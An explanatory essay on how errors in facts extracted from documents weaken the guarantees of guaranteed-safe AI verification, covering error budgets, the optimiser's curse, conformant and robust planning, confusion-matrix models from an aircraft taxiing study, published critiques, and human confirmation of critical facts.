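Current extractors are far from this accuracy on difficult documents. No system has reached an error rate as low as 1% on the hardest business paperwork. Even at that rate, adding the error rates for 200 facts gives an uninformative upper bound of 200% on the chance that at least one is wrong. If the errors were independent, that chance would be 87%.

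The facts are also easy to undercount, because a plan relies on what the planner's list leaves out as well as on what it contains. The 14-action plan for the warehouse uses seven facts. The problem file lists five of them: the positions of the forklift and the three pallets, and the empty forks. It has no line for the other two, which are that the hall–yard and yard–store doors aren't jammed. If the extractor misses a sentence saying that one of those doors is jammed, the plan fails.

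*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* does a similar calculation for errors over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. At 0.1% per step, this lower bound falls to 37% after 1,000 steps. The paper suggests keeping n small by approving a system for a short period and then verifying it again. But a shorter period doesn't correct facts that were wrong from the start, so k × e stays the same.

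### How a search favours false facts

The error budget works if someone chooses which facts to use before extracting them, but a planner chooses them after extraction, by comparing many possible plans and keeping the best one.

Suppose a buyer collects 100 quotes for an oak bench, all between £300 and £400, and an extractor gets 1% of the prices wrong. Half of the errors drop the last digit, so that £310 becomes £31, and the other half add a digit. The buyer's program then picks the cheapest quote. If any of the 100 prices has lost a digit, the program will pick one of those, so the price it uses is wrong 39% of the time (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰), even though only 1% of the extracted prices are wrong.

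The same thing happens in the warehouse. If the extractor misses a jam, the blocked route looks like a shortcut, and a search for the shortest plan will take it. If the extractor reports a jam that doesn't exist, the planner goes another way and loses a little time. The chosen plan is therefore more likely to contain mistakes that make it look better than mistakes that make it look worse.

The formula k × e still gives a valid limit if k counts every fact the planner could have used, not only those in the chosen plan. For the 100 quotes, that limit is 100%.

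Decision analysts call this effect the optimiser's curse. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a related point about specifications: a rough stand-in for "harm" may work well in normal conditions and then fail when a capable planner optimises for that stand-in. Extraction benchmarks give every field the same weight, so their error rates don't show how large the effect is for extracted facts. The effect should get worse as planners improve, since a more thorough search is more likely to find a false fact that makes a bad plan look good.

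### Allowing for several values

A world model can hold a set of possible values for a fact. Suppose one extractor reads an invoice total as £1,488 and another as £1,240. The world model keeps both, and the verifier has to show that a payment is safe whichever value is correct. The program can then pay £1,240 immediately and leave the remaining £248 for a person to decide.

Sets can also represent facts that a text doesn't mention. If nobody has said whether a door works, the model can include one starting state in which it works and another in which it is jammed. Conformant planning is the search for a plan that works from every possible starting state. Sets also reduce the planner's bias towards false facts. If a quote might be £31 or £310, a cautious planner has to judge it by the higher price.

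All this assumes that the set contains the true value. If both extractors misread the amount as £14,880, the set contains only that figure, and the program overpays even though its proof is valid. Statistical methods can produce sets that contain the true value 99.9% of the time, but with 200 such sets, the chance that at least one misses the true value can again be as high as 20%.

Sets of possible values also make plans harder to find. Twenty facts with two possible values each produce more than a million starting states. If any number of the warehouse doors might be jammed, no plan is certain to get the pallets into the store. The verifier would correctly reject every plan, and the pallets would not be moved.

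### Plans that work despite one wrong fact

Another approach keeps a single value for each fact but requires the plan to work even if any one value is wrong. Suppose the extractor has missed the jam, so the planner chooses the 11-action plan through the hall–store door. The verifier rechecks this plan with each of the three doors jammed in turn, and the plan fails when the hall–store door is jammed. The 14-action plan through the yard fails if either of the two doors on its route is jammed.

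A plan that can react passes all three tests, but no fixed sequence of actions does. The forklift tries the direct door and, if it won't open, goes through the third room instead. This works because when only one door is jammed, the other two still connect all the rooms.

Suppose each door has a 1% chance of being jammed without the record showing it. Either fixed plan uses two doors, so it fails up to 2% of the time. The reacting plan fails only if two doors are jammed, which happens about 0.03% of the time if the errors are independent.

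The chance that several facts are wrong at once depends heavily on whether errors are independent. With 200 facts and a 0.1% error rate, independent errors would make at least one fact wrong 18% of the time and two or more wrong 1.7% of the time. If errors always came in pairs, two or more facts could be wrong up to 10% of the time. Paired errors can happen when an extractor skips a paragraph about two jammed doors and gets both facts wrong. Since one missed note can make hundreds of fields wrong, it makes more sense to require that a plan still work if any one document is wrong than if any one fact is wrong.

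The system must also be able to discover the mistake safely. For example, a forklift can test whether a door is stuck without doing damage, but lifting a pallet to test whether it is too heavy is unsafe.

### Putting the error rate into the model

A third way is to describe the extractor's mistakes in the model itself. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that keeps a taxiing aeroplane near the centre line. A neural network uses a picture of the taxiway to estimate the plane's heading and its distance from the line, and a controller steers accordingly.

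No verifier could reason about every picture the camera might take, so the team replaced the camera and the network with a table of probabilities. They ran the network on 11,108 pictures for which they knew the plane's true position and counted its mistakes. The result is called a confusion matrix. This is the one for the heading:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
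|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 pictures) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, the model draws an estimated heading at random from the row for the true heading. The controller steers by that estimate, and the plane moves to a new true position for the next step. A program called a probabilistic model checker then calculates the chance that the plane leaves the taxiway or turns too far.

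The team also added a guard that rejects a picture when the network's internal activity resembles its activity during past mistakes. The network got the heading right on 76% of the pictures that passed, compared with 70% of all pictures, and the calculated risk of an accident fell. If the guard rejects too many pictures in a row, the system aborts.

A text extractor could have a table like this. Suppose it reports 95% of the jammed doors mentioned in maintenance notes and wrongly reports a jam for 1% of working doors. If the record lists a door as working, the chance that it is actually jammed depends on how common jams are. The chance is about 0.6% if 10% of doors are jammed and about 2% if 30% are. The confusion matrix doesn't contain that base rate, so someone has to estimate it separately. Păsăreanu's team didn't need a base rate because their calculation starts from a known true position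 and works forward to what the network would report.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that their method assumes representative, independent test pictures and conditions that don't change over time. The method can also miss rare mistakes. The network never read a left heading as a right one, so the model treats this as impossible, although zero errors in 2,101 pictures is compatible with a rate of up to 0.14%. The team calculated confidence intervals to allow for limited data, but not for mistakes they had never observed. The calculation with intervals covered only four steps in two hours, while the one without them covered 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

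The method is riskier with documents than with cameras because an extractor typically reads a note once, so its mistake stays in the record. A camera takes a new picture at every step, so the next estimate may correct a bad one. If the extractor misses a jam 5% of the time, the record will be wrong at all ten steps of a plan 5% of the time. Under a model with independent errors at each step, that chance would be about one in ten trillion. The table also works much better for fields with a few possible values, such as a heading or the state of a door, than for names or amounts.

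Later work relaxes some of the assumptions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses a separate table for each environmental condition. For documents, this would mean a separate table for each type of document, with enough labelled examples to fill each one. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) adds a step that tests the guarantee against data from the setting where the system will operate. Radu Călinescu, who worked on the aeroplane study, now leads a project on modelling and verification under uncertainty, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*.

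### Critics and replies

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), the most detailed criticism of the proposal, argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so a guarantee about the physical world can only cover a rough approximation of it. Dickson gives the example of the Perseverance rover's landing on Mars, for which engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain bugs, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself. In one analysis of Mars missions, software accounted for only about 20% of the risk of failure.

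Dickson also expects that the initial conditions for most serious AI threats will be unavailable, since collecting such data is often the hardest and most expensive part of modelling. This point comes closest to the extraction problem, but Dickson is mainly thinking of data that nobody has yet, such as a complete map of a human brain. Extraction deals with facts that somebody has already written down, such as an invoice total or the state of a door. Reading these reliably is easier, though the error budget shows that it is still hard.

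Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a model doesn't need to be exact, as long as everything it asserts is true. For example, it might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50, which is enough for a proof that needs nothing more precise. Initial conditions can likewise be ranges. This is convincing for physical quantities, because a pallet can't weigh more than the lorry that brought it could carry, but much less so for yes-or-no facts. A model that allows for the council either approving or rejecting Harrow & Lint's bid contains no information about which it did.

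Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that reality is too complex to model in this way. In the discussion below Ammann's reply, Hatfield-Dodds dismisses the idea that useful approximations of this kind are feasible and asks for a working demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that supporters describe narrow, well-understood fields when they argue that the approach is feasible, but AI in general when they argue that it is important. The complaint is fair, because the fields where a verifier can get its facts most easily, such as software, are also the furthest from the open-ended systems that motivated the proposal.

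A system's guarantee holds only if certain assumptions do, and monitoring the running system checks those assumptions. This answers Hatfield-Dodds's further objection that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) had already recommended that engineers work out the weakest assumptions under which a system is safe, and choose ones that the system can check while it runs. In the warehouse, a sensor on each door would do this. Other extracted facts, such as whether a contract clause applies, have no sensor to check them.

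The specification can include probabilities of harm, as Agustin Martinez Suñe points out in reply to Dickson, although critics sometimes describe the proposal as a promise of zero failures. A guarantee of at most d + k × e would therefore qualify if the people affected found the number acceptable.

### Getting critical facts another way

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI recommend starting in narrow fields. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests power grids and supply chains, and accepts that chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended. A grid operator gets most of its facts from meters. But supply-chain facts such as delivery dates and contract conditions often arrive by email, so choosing a narrow field reduces the need for extraction but doesn't eliminate it.

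The source could also send the fact as data. If Harrow & Lint sent its invoice as a structured record with a digital signature, the buyer's program wouldn't need an extractor and could detect any change made on the way. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, who co-wrote the 2024 proposal, argues more broadly that engineers should design systems so that others can verify them, instead of trying to verify existing ones. A signature shows who sent a value, but not that the value is true, since Harrow & Lint could sign an invoice with the wrong total. The buyer would also still need an extractor for every supplier that sends a PDF.

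The remaining option is for people to confirm the facts, which takes less work if they check only those the proof uses, a list many solvers can produce. Confirming 200 facts at two minutes each takes under seven hours. If the checker catches 80% of the errors, the upper bound on the chance of a wrong fact falls from 20% to 4%. The verifier can shorten the list further by changing each fact in turn and keeping only those whose change breaks the proof.

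Confirming facts after the planner has chosen a plan also works well against the optimiser's curse. For the 100 quotes, a person checks only the price the program picked. If it is wrong, the program picks again. Assuming the person notices every missing digit, this takes one and a half checks on average, and no price the buyer finally relies on is missing a digit.

The checker needs to know what would make the fact false, such as a later amendment. It is safer to confirm a critical fact with whoever is responsible for it. For the school contract, that means asking the council whether it has approved the bid.
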